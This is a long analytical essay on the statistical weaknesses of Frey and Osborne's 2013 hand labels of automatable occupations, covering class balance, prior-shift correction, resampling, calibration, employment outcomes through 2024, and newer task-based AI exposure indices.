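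## Class balance and the missing hard cases

In many occupational families, a large majority of the labels are the same, but the full set of 70 is nearly balanced, with 37 ones and 33 zeros.

Balance matters because a model can score well on an unbalanced set without ever predicting the rarer label. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision tree that classified about 97 percent of a set of mammograms correctly, when always predicting the more common label would have been correct for 97.68 percent. The Oxford labels do not have this problem, since a model that always predicted 1 would match only 53 percent of them.

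The imbalance is within kinds of work. The table below uses Coelli and Borland's grouping. Its last column gives their figures for the share of US jobs in each group that Frey and Osborne's classifier put at high risk, with a cut-off of 0.7.

| Kind of work | Labeled 1 | Labeled 0 | Share labeled 1 | Jobs at high risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | 13 | 24 | 35% | 12% |
| Routine cognitive | 9 | 0 | 100% | 81% |
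| Routine manual | 10 | 1 | 91% | 61% |
| Non-routine manual | 5 | 8 | 38% | 49% |
| All | 37 | 33 | 53% | 48% |

Labeling every routine job automatable and every other job not automatable reproduces 51 of the 70 labels, or 73 percent, without any O*NET ratings or training. This rule matches the labels for 19 of the 20 routine jobs and 32 of the 50 non-routine ones. The grouping is coarse, and it counts judicial law clerks as routine and medical transcriptionists as non-routine, but swapping those two would leave the total at 51.

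The classifier learned more than this rule. If ties count as half, the rule has an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.894 for the classifier on held-out labels. The difference must come mostly from the non-routine jobs, where the labels are mixed. But a crude pattern predicts many of those labels too. Nine of the 13 non-routine cognitive jobs labelled automatable are in business and finance, and extending the rule to label every business and financial job automatable makes it match 58 of the 70 labels. That figure is inflated, because the extension was chosen after looking at the labels.

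Plumbers were the only routine job labeled 0, so the classifier had almost no data from which to learn what makes a routine job hard to automate. The published probabilities largely repeat the pattern in the labels, with most routine jobs at high risk and few non-routine cognitive ones. Non-routine manual work is the exception. The share of these jobs at high risk is larger than the share of 1s among their labels, partly because the classifier gave waiters a high probability even though the experts had labeled them 0.

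### Labeling only the sure cases

Frey and Osborne reasonably labeled only the occupations they felt sure about, since guesses about doubtful ones are more likely to be wrong. They wanted to use the occupations "about which we are most certain" to predict the remaining 632 with a model, so that the doubtful cases would all be judged by the same standard.

The American Action Forum objects that choosing occupations everyone agrees on does not reduce bias, because people can agree on a mistake. To see how much this can matter, suppose five experts judge 100 occupations. They share a misconception about ten of them and all get those ten wrong. On each of the other 90, each expert independently has a 20 percent chance of being wrong.

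All five will agree on about 30 of the 90, nearly always correctly, and on the ten they have misunderstood. About a quarter of their unanimous answers will therefore be wrong. A majority vote on all 100 occupations would get only about 15 percent wrong, because requiring unanimity discards many correct answers but keeps every shared mistake.

The result reverses if the experts shared a misconception about only one occupation in 100. Keeping the unanimous cases would then cut the error rate from about 7 percent to 3 percent. Frey and Osborne's choice was therefore a good one only if the group's mistakes were mostly individual, and nobody knows whether they were. The group selected occupations by confidence, which is not quite the same as unanimity, although a shared belief tends to make people confident too.

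Selecting by confidence also leaves out the hardest cases to classify. Intharah and colleagues list borderline examples and overlap between classes among the main difficulties in this kind of problem. Frey and Osborne trained their classifier on few such examples but used it to score every disputed occupation in the economy.

The held-out test also lacks hard cases. Both halves of every split contained only occupations that the group felt sure about, so the AUC of 0.894 measures performance on clear cases. It would probably be lower on disputed ones, though the labels for those would also be less reliable. The classifier gave 13 of the 70 occupations intermediate probabilities, between 0.3 and 0.7, but the experts had found those occupations clear.

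### How the share of ones affects every probability

The 53 percent share of ones reflects which occupations the group chose to label, not how much of the economy is automatable. The group could presumably have labeled ten more kinds of clerk with equal confidence, raising the share to 59 percent, or ten more kinds of doctor, lowering it to 46 percent.

A classifier learns the share of occupations labelled automatable in its training data. Frey and Osborne's classifier also starts every occupation at a probability of 0.5, which suits a balanced set but would be too high if few occupations were automatable. It gave 57 percent of the 702 occupations a probability above 0.5.

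There is a standard correction for training on the wrong share. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the predicted probability, *s* the share of ones in the training set and *t* the true share. Then

corrected *p* = (*t*/*s*) × *p* / [(*t*/*s*) × *p* + ((1 − *t*)/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − *p*)]

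In the Oxford set, *s* is 37/70, or 0.529. If 20 percent of occupations were truly automatable, *t*/*s* would be 0.378 and (1 − *t*)/(1 − *s*) would be 1.697. A prediction of 0.70 would become

0.378 × 0.70 / (0.378 × 0.70 + 1.697 × 0.30) ≈ 0.34

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) expresses the same adjustment as a constant shift in log-odds. In this example, that means subtracting 1.5 from every occupation's score *f*.

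The next table applies the correction for three possible true shares. The lowest is close to McKinsey's estimate of the share of occupations that are fully automatable. The highest is the share of occupations for which a majority of Stephany and Lorenz's Austrian experts said yes.

| Published probability | If 5% are automatable | If 20% are | If 37% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
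| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 0.94 (accountants and auditors) | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 (telemarketers) | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

If the true share of automatable occupations were 20 percent, rather than the training set's 53 percent, only occupations with a published probability above about 0.91 would still exceed the high-risk threshold of 0.7. By Coelli and Borland's figures, the share of jobs at high risk would fall from 48 percent to between 17 and 31 percent. A true share above 53 percent would raise the probabilities. Neither adjustment would change the AUC, so the held-out test could not show whether the training set had the right share of automatable occupations.

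### What the correction assumes

The correction is valid only if the labeled occupations differ from the rest in nothing but their share of ones. Saerens and colleagues state that researchers must have chosen the training cases by their class alone, not by their features.

*Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes but the probability of a label given those features does not. The Oxford group picked occupations by its confidence in the label, which depends on both the job and the answer. If it had picked them by their O*NET ratings alone, the result would have been covariate shift, and a correct prediction of 0.70 would have needed no adjustment.

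King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, show how this kind of selection can mislead. Suppose researchers compare liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who do not have the disease. The patients not only have cancer but have also sought care and found the right specialist. Similarly, automatable occupations that experts find clear-cut, such as file clerk, may not be representative of those they argue about.

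The figure of 0.34 therefore shows how sensitive the probabilities are to the share of ones, but it is not a better estimate of any occupation's risk. Classifiers are also often overconfident, so *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) recommends calibrating their probabilities to match observed frequencies before using them to adjust for a new share.

Saerens and colleagues also give a procedure for estimating the true share of a class when it is unknown. It starts with a guess at the share, uses that guess to correct the predicted probabilities for the unlabeled cases, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guesses stabilize. In one experiment on artificial data, they trained a neural network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it on data where one class had a true share of 10 percent. The procedure estimated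 that share at 14.7 percent, and correcting the outputs raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 percent.

The procedure would at best estimate how many of the 702 occupations the Oxford group would have labeled 1 if it had labeled them all, not how many can be automated.

### Would a random sample have been better?

A random sample of occupations would have given an unbiased estimate of the share the experts would consider automatable, but it might have been badly unbalanced. If that share were 20 percent, a sample of 70 would include about 14 occupations labelled 1. At 5 percent, it would include three or four, which is too few to train on.

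King and Zeng's work on rare events such as wars gives some support to a balanced set. They write that when events and non-events are equally easy to collect, equal numbers of each are close to the best design in many situations. But cases must be selected at random within each class, and the probabilities must be corrected afterward using the known true share of events. The Oxford labels were not selected at random within each class, and the true share of automatable occupations is not known.

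The costs also differ between wars and occupations. Historians already know which countries went to war, so a researcher can pick the wars first and then pay to measure their features. For occupations, the O*NET ratings are free but the labels are scarce, so a researcher can't deliberately collect more occupations labelled 1 without first asking experts which ones they are.

### Stratified splits and class weights

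Researchers who have an unbalanced set of labels can use several standard remedies, but most of them do little for a set of 70.

A stratified split gives each part of the data the same ratio of ones to zeros. Frey and Osborne split their occupations at random into halves of 35, so the number of ones in each half would usually have fallen between 14 and 23. Stratifying would have fixed it at 18 or 19 and made the test slightly less noisy. But plumbers are the only routine job labeled 0, and they can be in only one half, so the other half would still lack a job of this kind.

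Class weights make some labels count more than others in training. Researchers often use them to give a rare class more influence, which raises its predicted probabilities. King and Zeng instead use them to restore the true share of each class. If the true share of 1s were 20 percent, each 1 in the Oxford set would get a weight of 0.38 and each 0 a weight of 1.70. This would lower the probabilities much as the formula does, but the 70 unevenly weighted labels would carry about as much information as 49 equally weighted ones. Weighting by kind of work would be even riskier, because a single label, plumbers, would represent every routine job that machines can't do.

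### Resampling

Resampling changes the training set. Oversampling duplicates cases from the rare class, and undersampling discards cases from the common one. SMOTE, a popular method, creates synthetic cases by blending a rare case with one of its nearest neighbors in the same class.

The evidence for resampling is poor when the goal is a reliable probability. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods on ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients. None improved the AUC systematically, and the probabilities generally got worse. In a dataset where 4 percent of people had undiagnosed diabetes, for example, undersampling left one model's AUC at 0.83 but raised the mean squared error of its probabilities (the Brier score) from 0.027 to 0.184. Andersen and colleagues advise training on the original data and moving the decision threshold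 instead.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that SMOTE did little harm to calibration, while undersampling did a lot of harm on very unbalanced data, largely because it left too few cases to estimate probabilities from. Recalibrating the model afterward repaired the damage, but Intharah and colleagues cite a simulation study in which recalibration did not always work. After SMOTE, adjusting the probabilities for the changed class shares is no substitute for recalibration, because the synthetic cases also change the distribution of features within each class.

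Andersen and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to extremely small, highly unbalanced datasets, and their smallest dataset had 768 people. Rebalancing the Oxford labels faces more basic obstacles. The set is already balanced overall, so any rebalancing would have to be within each kind of work. Undersampling to equal numbers of ones and zeros within each kind would leave 38 occupations and remove routine cognitive work altogether. Plumbers are the only routine job labeled 0, so SMOTE would have no similar job to blend with them to create a second, and duplicating them would add no information.

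Anyone who resamples should split the data into training and test sets first. Otherwise, copies or blends of the test cases can end up in the training set and inflate the results. Intharah and colleagues estimate that this mistake occurs in 37 percent of published applications of SMOTE.

### Precision, recall and calibration

Better measures can't fix a set of labels, but they can expose problems that the AUC misses. Precision, the share of positive answers that are right, depends on how common ones are. Intharah and colleagues show this with a formula, in which recall is another name for sensitivity:

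precision = recall × *t* / [recall × *t* + false positive rate × (1 − *t*)]

At a cut-off of 0.7, Frey and Osborne's classifier had a precision of 94 percent on the 70 labels. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 77 percent if 20 percent of occupations were automatable, and 41 percent if 5 percent were. These figures are probably too high, because the classifier was trained on the same labels.

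The two occupations that the experts labelled 0 but the classifier flagged as automatable, waiters and hunters, are both non-routine manual jobs. In that group, five of the classifier's seven positive answers match the experts' labels, while in the other three groups all of them do. These are too few cases to prove that the classifier is worse at such work, but non-routine manual jobs seem a good place to collect more labels.

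If the predictions are well calibrated, about 70 percent of the occupations with predictions near 0.7 should be labeled 1. Eight of the labeled occupations have published probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.70, and the experts labeled six of them 1. Six out of eight is consistent with good calibration, but also with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 97 percent. A proper check would use held-out predictions and far more labels, drawn from a representative set of occupations, because good calibration on cases chosen for their clarity is weak evidence of good calibration on the disputed ones.

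## Checking the labels against what happened

Good calibration would show only that the probabilities match the experts' opinions. To find out whether the opinions were right, researchers need evidence about machines and jobs since 2013.

The evidence that can test the labels depends on what Frey and Osborne claimed. In 2018 they wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and that it did not indicate how fast automation would happen. They pointed to their original disclaimer that they were estimating what computers could do over an unspecified number of years, not how many jobs employers would automate. In the 2017 journal version, they also said they were not forecasting how employment would shift between occupations.

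On these terms, employment figures can hardly refute a label, because employment also depends on costs and demand, and the label has no deadline. But the same paper suggested "perhaps a decade or two" for the high-risk jobs, and many readers have used the scores to anticipate job losses, so it is fair to ask how well the scores predict them.

Coelli and Borland accepted the disclaimer. They tested only whether occupations with higher predicted probabilities of automation grew more slowly than others, not whether 47 percent of jobs were disappearing.

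### Employment from 2013 to 2018

They regressed the percentage change in each occupation's employment from 2013 to 2018 on the predicted probability, giving larger occupations more weight. The data covered 701 of the 702 occupations, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish employment for hunters and trappers. They then added other descriptions of the occupations to see whether the probability still helped predict the change in employment. Standard errors are in parentheses.

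| Included in the regression | Coefficient on predicted probability | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | −6.59 (2.40) | 2.4% |
| Probability and the routine and manual categories | −2.69 (2.85) | 8.4% |
| The categories alone | | 8.2% |
| Probability and an index of routine tasks | −1.59 (4.19) | 5.4% |
| Probability and demand for perception and manipulation | −7.72 (2.07) | 5.8% |

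In the first regression, predicted growth over the five years is 13.0 percent for an occupation with a probability of 0 and 6.4 percent for one with a probability of 1. The difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.006), so the ranking contained some information about employment, but it explains only 2.4 percent of the variation. The high-risk occupations as a group grew by about 7.4 percent, compared with 10.9 percent for the rest, and that gap could be chance (*p* = 0.148).

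When Coelli and Borland added the standard categories, routine or non-routine and cognitive or manual, the coefficient shrank to −2.69 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They concluded that the Oxford scores add nothing to what economists could already forecast from the categories. Results were similar for 2010 to 2018, when the coefficient was −7.05 for the probability alone and 1.90, with the wrong sign, after they added the categories.

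Coelli and Borland's conclusion is slightly too strong, because failing to find any added value in the scores does not show that there is none. The 95 percent range around −2.69 runs from about −8.3 to 2.9, which includes the original −6.59. The estimate is so imprecise partly because the scores largely follow the categories, which makes the two explanations hard to separate in the regression.

The categories also did well because one group grew much more slowly than the others. Routine cognitive occupations, which here means office and sales work, grew by about 1 percent, while routine manual occupations and both non-routine groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. Someone who predicted in 2013 only that office and sales employment would stagnate could have matched the whole scheme's forecasting record.

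One result favors Frey and Osborne's reasoning over their scores. Coelli and Borland divided employment into thirds by how much perception and manipulation the occupations require. Employment in the third that required the least grew about 6 percentage points less than in the middle third (*p* = 0.049). This is the expected result if these skills protect jobs, but the scores imply the opposite. The evidence is weak because employment in the third that required the most also grew somewhat less than in the middle third, and many of the jobs that require little manual work are presumably the same stagnant office jobs.

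### Personal care aides

The classifier rated personal care aides as high risk, but their employment nearly doubled, from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018. This occupation accounts for nearly a fifth of the growth in high-risk jobs. Without it, high-risk jobs would have grown by about 6 percent instead of 7.4 percent.

The growth shows that the score was a poor predictor of employment, but the work may still have been automatable. A growing population usually increases the demand for labor even when productivity is rising, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics article on automation and employment trends.

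Another reason not to blame the experts for this case is that they never labeled personal care aides. The nearest occupation among the 70 they did label is childcare workers, which they labeled 0, so the high score came from the classifier. The classifier also produced most of the scores in these regressions, since only 69 of the 701 occupations have a hand label. Coelli and Borland attribute the poor forecasts to the labeling, but they did not compare employment growth between the occupations labeled 1 and those labeled 0.

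### Comparisons that run to 2024

Some critics have ignored the disclaimer. ITIF's *Oops* (2022), a short article from a technology-policy think tank, treats the 47 percent as a forecast of lost jobs and objects that the US economy had added 16 million jobs. It reports that from 2013 to the end of 2021, employment grew by 16.4 percent among insurance underwriters, whom the experts had labeled 1 (automatable), and shrank by 8.9 percent among recreational therapists, who had the lowest risk score. Two occupations are weak evidence, but across all of them ITIF found a correlation of 0.26 between risk and job loss, which is weak but in the direction the scores would suggest. The data end before ChatGPT was released.

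In a more recent comparison from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) followed employment in 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. They started with a Microsoft study that listed the 40 occupations where its Copilot assistant was most applicable and the 40 where it was least, and kept those they could match to an Oxford score. These are not the same 70 occupations that the Oxford group labeled.

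| Risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or above) | 36 | −3% | 21 |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | 11 |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | 8 |

The low-risk group did best, but even a small occupation can shift a group's average because every occupation counts equally. The number of people working as models rose by 131 percent, and leaving out that occupation changes the high-risk average from −3 to −6 percent, the same as for the moderate group. The share of occupations that shrank differs less between the groups, at 58, 61 and 50 percent.

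The period also includes the pandemic, and Broady and colleagues do not compare it with earlier trends. Without that comparison, job losses are weak evidence about machine learning, because an occupation may already have been shrinking due to older software or offshoring. This limits how far the scores are supported by the 51 percent fall in telemarketing jobs and the 47 percent fall in switchboard operator jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics article compared growth since 1999 with official projections to 2029 for occupations that writers on automation often cite as vulnerable, and found little sign that job losses had accelerated with the new technology.

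Eight of the occupations in the Chicago tables also have a hand label, which allows a small comparison with the labels themselves.

| Occupation | Hand label | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard operators | 1 | −47% |
| Dishwashers | 1 | −8% |
| Technical writers | 1 | +9% |
| Motorboat operators | 1 | +12% |
| Computer-controlled machine tool operators | 1 | +17% |
| Market research analysts | 1 | +27% |
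| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 1 | +28% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0 | −8% |

Employment grew in five of the seven occupations labeled 1 and fell in the only one labeled 0. These eight occupations were chosen for their Copilot scores, so the sample is too small and selective to be conclusive, but it provides no evidence that the labels predicted changes in employment over these years.

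### Unemployment and changes in skills

Employment can also hide job losses. If a company dismisses workers who cannot use a new system and hires others who can, employment stays the same. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore used monthly records of unemployment benefits from every US state from 2010 to 2020. For each group of occupations, they calculated

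unemployment risk = people receiving benefits / (people receiving benefits + people employed)

Unemployment risk often moved independently of employment. Among computer and mathematical workers in Nebraska, for example, it rose along with the group's share of employment.

In their 2023 preprint, Frank and colleagues tested how well various exposure scores predict unemployment risk. They report that Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 0.1 percent of the variation in this risk across occupations, states and months. The best single score, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7 percent, which is surprising because it was derived from Frey and Osborne's probabilities. It may have done better because it also uses workers' education and income, which may help predict who loses a job.

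All the scores together explained 29.1 percent of the variation. Adding them to a model that already included education, skills, state and season raised the share explained from 57.9 to 76.2 percent. Frank and colleagues think this suggests that each score captures a different aspect of exposure, and they warn against relying on any single score.

The 0.1 percent is a poor result for the Oxford scores, but the test is badly suited to them because the benefit records identify only broad occupational groups. Occupations with very different scores, such as lawyers and paralegals, fall into the same group, and averaging removes most of the detail in the 702 scores. The scores did better on changes in required skills. Using O*NET data on about 700 occupations, Frank and colleagues found that these changes were larger in occupations with higher Oxford probabilities. This is consistent with machines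 having altered jobs more often than they eliminated them, although other things also change what a job requires.

### What machines in 2026 reveal about labels from 2013

Evidence about technology is closer to what the experts were judging than evidence about employment. Although they judged the equipment of 2013, later machines can still expose some mistakes, because technology rarely goes backward. If *z* is again the true label and the tasks stay the same,

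*z* in 2013 ≤ *z* in 2026

If machines cannot do a whole job in 2026, they could not do it in 2013 either, so a label of 1 was a mistake. But a label of 0 may have been correct in 2013 even if machines can do the job now.

The table compares six of the labels with the technology of late 2026.

| Occupation | Hand label | Work machines can do | Work that still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers | 1 | Drive passengers around parts of some cities | Driving elsewhere, helping passengers in and out |
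| Dishwashers | 1 | Wash and dry loaded racks | Scraping, sorting and stacking dishes, cleaning the kitchen |
| Economists | 0 | Analyze data, write code, draft reports | Advising and questioning officials in person |
| Physicists | 0 | Derive results, run simulations, analyze measurements | Building and adjusting experiments |
| Lawyers | 0 | Research cases, draft and review documents | Appearing in court, negotiating face to face |
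| Fashion designers | 0 | Produce designs from a written description | Handling fabric, fitting garments |

Of the experts' labels, the 1 (automatable) for taxi drivers has the strongest support. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. In 2013 no car could do this without a person ready to take over, so the label was premature under the original wording. As a forecast for the next decade or two, it has held up well for the driving itself.

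The label for dishwashers is harder to defend. Dishwashing machines were common long before 2013, and the people who hold the job do the tasks the machines don't. *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) concludes that language modeling has overcome its bottleneck since 2013 but general-purpose manipulation has not. If robots still cannot clear, sort and stack dishes in an ordinary kitchen, they could not do so when the experts gave the job a 1. The label is defensible only if we allow generously for reorganizing the work, such as by having a restaurant switch to disposable plates.

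Judging by the Chicago figures, restaurants still need dishwashers. The number of dishwashers fell by 8 percent from 2019 to 2024, but their pay rose by 36 percent, well above the average for the high-risk group. Broady and colleagues suggest that employers may have raised wages in physically demanding jobs because they had trouble finding staff.

The four zeros were reasonable in 2013 and are probably still correct under the all-tasks rule, since each job has tasks that need a person. Economists are perhaps the closest to a 1, because they mostly produce analysis and text.

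The labels of 0 (not automatable) have held up better than the reasons for them. Broady and colleagues review evidence that the need for creative and social intelligence is less of a bottleneck to automation than it was. In one experiment, people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as those by humans. In another, several language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people.

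These tests are narrow. Choosing the right answer about a character's feelings is easier than noticing that a witness is hiding something, and in a third study ChatGPT's answers to medical questions offered less hope and reassurance than people's answers. Even so, the results make it risky to assume that a high rating for originality or social perceptiveness protects a job from automation. Frey and Osborne's classifier learned that assumption from the labels, and a new model trained on the same labels in 2026 would learn it too.

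### Frey and Osborne's reappraisal

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Frey and Osborne largely stood by their earlier view. In an article on the University of Oxford website, they wrote that many jobs would be automated, "but not because of the latest wave of Generative AI". They expected the bottlenecks they had identified in 2013 to keep limiting automation for the foreseeable future unless there were major breakthroughs. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where Frey works, they thought companies would use generative AI mainly for low-stakes work such as customer service, because the models made many mistakes that nobody could explain.

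Frey and Osborne defended the creative bottleneck by arguing that AI does best when somebody can state the goal, such as the score in a video game. Fortune (2023) quotes them asking what a machine should optimize for if the aim is something entirely new. Frey told the magazine that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

The argument is better as a point about choosing goals than as a limit on what machines can produce. Plenty of creative work starts with a goal someone else has set. A client tells a fashion designer what the collection is for, and an employer tells a programmer what the software should do. Programming was still mostly human work when Frey and Osborne wrote. Broady and colleagues report that by February 2026, Spotify had announced that most of its developers no longer needed to write their own code and only reviewed code written by AI.

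The reappraisal also seems to conflict with some of the 2013 labels. Fortune reports Frey and Osborne's view that AI works best in structured environments, such as automated warehouses, and less well in unpredictable ones, for which it gives the open road as an example. But in 2013 the Oxford group labeled taxi, bus and delivery drivers 1, or automatable, based on the equipment then available. If the open road was still difficult for AI in 2023, those labels were premature. The example may be Fortune's own, so Frey and Osborne did not necessarily concede this.

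### Comparing the 2013 scores with a new index

In June 2026, Gao and Huang compared their new index with Frey and Osborne's probabilities and found that the most and least exposed kinds of work had changed places.

The researchers started from O*NET's list of work activities, which are more detailed than occupations. They used language models to break 1,961 of these activities into 15,817 small steps, such as cutting a damaged section of pipe or testing a repair. They then grouped steps with similar descriptions, without using any exposure scores, and calculated each group's average exposure under the new index and under the Oxford probabilities. For the Oxford probabilities, they gave each activity the scores of the occupations that involve it.

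| Kind of work | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | New index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work with tools | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Monitoring physical equipment | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Analyzing data | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Planning and design | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The reversal is limited to these extremes. Across individual occupations, the correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.08, so an occupation's 2013 score barely predicts its place in the new index. A full reversal would have produced a correlation near −1.

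Gao and Huang attribute the change to technology moving from physical routines to language. Across 618 occupations, the 2013 probability tends to be lower where handling language makes up more of the work (a correlation of −0.40), and AI has since become able to handle language. To check whether changes in the jobs could be responsible, they repeated the comparison with O*NET's activity lists from March 2014, and the reversal remained.

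Part of the reversal comes from what each index measures, as they acknowledge, since the Oxford scores also cover robots and most recent indices focus on generative AI. For the new index, language models rated both the technical capability to automate each activity and the business risk of doing so, and a high risk could rule out automation however capable the technology was. A low score can therefore mean that a machine could do the work but a company would consider it too risky.

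Gao and Huang cite an index by Felten and colleagues as evidence that the reversal is more than a matter of definition. The index, based on ratings by crowdworkers between 2018 and 2021 without help from language models, already ranked planning and data analysis above physical work. But it covers only cognitive uses of AI, so we would expect it to rank physical work low in any year. And because it predates ChatGPT, it suggests that the choice of technology matters at least as much as the date.

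The Oxford classifier probably exaggerates the contrast too. Gao and Huang write that experts in 2013 expected machines to take over structured physical work and to struggle with language and planning. But the classifier's probabilities rise with dexterity more steeply than the hand labels justify, so some of the 0.70 for physical work comes from how the classifier extended the labels. A comparison based on the 70 labels alone might show a smaller reversal.

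Other recent studies also find that newer measures identify different workers. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, compared several indices of exposure to AI and found that they converge on high-wage jobs, whereas Frey and Osborne's high-risk jobs tend to be low-paid. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that occupations with higher Oxford scores offer less job satisfaction and meaning, while those with higher scores on a 2023 index of exposure to language models offer slightly more. This result shows how much a study's conclusions can depend on its choice of index, though job satisfaction doesn't measure whether a machine can do the job.

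The 2013 ranking is closer to indices that cover automation in general than to those restricted to AI. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) compared the Oxford probabilities with its own measure of overall automation exposure and found a modest positive relation across 582 occupations. This would make sense if the scores appear dated in large part because the newer indices have a narrower focus.

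## Better ways to collect automation labels

The newer indices also depend on someone's choice of question, scale and raters. In 2013 Frey and Osborne asked a small group for yes-or-no judgments on whether whole occupations could be automated, and published one answer for each. Osborne later helped run two studies that changed nearly every part of this design.

### Asking about tasks

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, asked 156 experts about individual tasks. Each expert saw several occupations and the five tasks that O*NET rates as most important in each. For lawyers, these ranged from representing clients in court to interpreting laws for businesses. The question was "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" For each task, the experts chose one of four levels or "unsure":

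| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not automatable today |
| 2 | Mostly not automatable; a person does most of it |
| 3 | Mostly automatable; still needs a person |
| 4 | Completely automatable |

This question is clearer than the 2013 question. It has no condition about big data, separates partial from full automation, and lets experts say they don't know. But it still doesn't specify how much an employer may reorganize the work.

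The survey again covered 70 occupations, but Duckworth and colleagues chose them to represent the range of O*NET ratings, with a preference for large occupations, rather than because anyone felt sure how to label them. They collected 4,599 answers about roughly 350 tasks, or about 13 per task. Nearly all the experts had academic experience in a relevant field, mostly computer science, machine learning or robotics, so they were still judging the work of roofers and dental assistants from a written description.

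Answers about only the five most important tasks also can't show whether a whole occupation is automatable, because machines may be unable to do one of the minor tasks. Duckworth and colleagues instead gave each occupation an average score, weighted by importance.

### Weighing raters by how far they agree

Duckworth and colleagues combined the 13 answers for each task using Independent Bayesian Classifier Combination, which estimates how reliable each rater is and gives more reliable raters more weight.

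In a simplified example, three raters answer yes or no. The method has estimated how often each rater says yes, and they now disagree about a new task.

| Rater | Says yes if the task is automatable | Says yes if it is not | Answer for the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | No |
| B | 60% | 40% | Yes |
| C | 60% | 40% | Yes |

A majority vote gives yes. The weighted method starts from even odds and multiplies them by what each answer implies:

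odds of yes = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 0.25

Odds of 0.25 are a probability of 20 percent, so the method sides with A.

The method can also correct for a rater's tendency to favor one answer. Suppose an enthusiast says yes to 95 percent of automatable tasks and 80 percent of the others. A yes from this rater multiplies the odds that a task is automatable by only 1.19, but a no divides them by four. This would help with experts like those in Walsh's survey, who differed widely in how readily they said yes.

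Nobody knows the true answers, so the method has to estimate the percentages from the ratings. Roughly, it guesses the answers from what most raters said, measures how well each rater matches those guesses, uses the results to improve the guesses, and repeats the last two steps until the guesses stop changing. It therefore treats raters who often agree with the others as reliable.

The method fails when raters share a mistake. Suppose A and B wrongly believe robots can already clear restaurant tables, while C knows they can't. A and B outvote C on every such task, so C looks unreliable. If the method estimates that A and B are 90 percent accurate and C is no better than a coin toss, the odds of yes are 9 × 9 × 1 = 81 to 1. It then gives the wrong answer a probability of about 99 percent, which is higher than a simple vote of two to one would suggest.

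The method is called "independent" because it assumes that raters make their mistakes separately. Experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences probably make some of the same mistakes. The assumption also makes the combined labels more extreme. If 13 raters are all like B and C, a vote of nine to four becomes a probability of 88 percent. Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are more polarized than simple averages, but argue that they are more representative when some raters are unreliable.

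Their results suggest a bias that the experts may share. Of the 120 O*NET ratings in their model, the three that lowered automatability most were installation, programming and technology design. They remark that the experts who answered are relatively safe from automation "or misperceive themselves to be". If machine-learning researchers all overrate how hard their own work is to automate, weighting their answers by agreement will not correct the error.

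### From rated tasks to 2,067 activities

O*NET groups its tasks into more general work activities, such as "maintain client records". Duckworth and colleagues report in a workshop version of the study that the survey produced labels for 314 activities, and that they used these labels to score the other 1,753.

They used an ordinal Gaussian process. As in the 2013 classifier, an unobserved score *f* varies smoothly with the O*NET ratings. The difference is that a series of thresholds divides the range of *f* into ordered levels. In the standard version,

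P(label is at most level *j*) = Φ(*b*ⱼ − *f*)

where *b*ⱼ is the threshold above level *j* and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The model estimates the thresholds, so it does not have to assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

Duckworth and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within half a point of the combined label.

| Method | Predictions within half a point |
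|---|---|
| Ordinal Gaussian process | 64.5% |
| Ordinary Gaussian process | 64.3% |
| Neural network | 60.4% |
| Giving every activity the average label | 57.5% |
| Random forest | 51.7% |
| Ordinal regression | 45.1% |

The best model beat a constant guess by only seven percentage points. This is much less impressive than the AUC of 0.894 in 2013, but the test was harder because the labels had more levels and included cases that had not been chosen for being clear.

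A likely reason for the small gain is that the experts judged tasks, but O*NET has no skill ratings for individual tasks. Duckworth and colleagues gave each task the ratings of its whole occupation, then averaged them over the tasks in each activity. A lawyer's court appearances and legal research therefore start with the same 120 numbers, and the model could distinguish tasks only by who does them. The experts' label for maintaining student records was 3.5, but the model predicted 1.55, probably because the people who keep such records are mostly teachers, and teaching scores low. For processing customers' bills, the label was 4 and the prediction 2.55.

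The shared ratings also allow leakage, because two activities from the same occupation can be on opposite sides of a random split.

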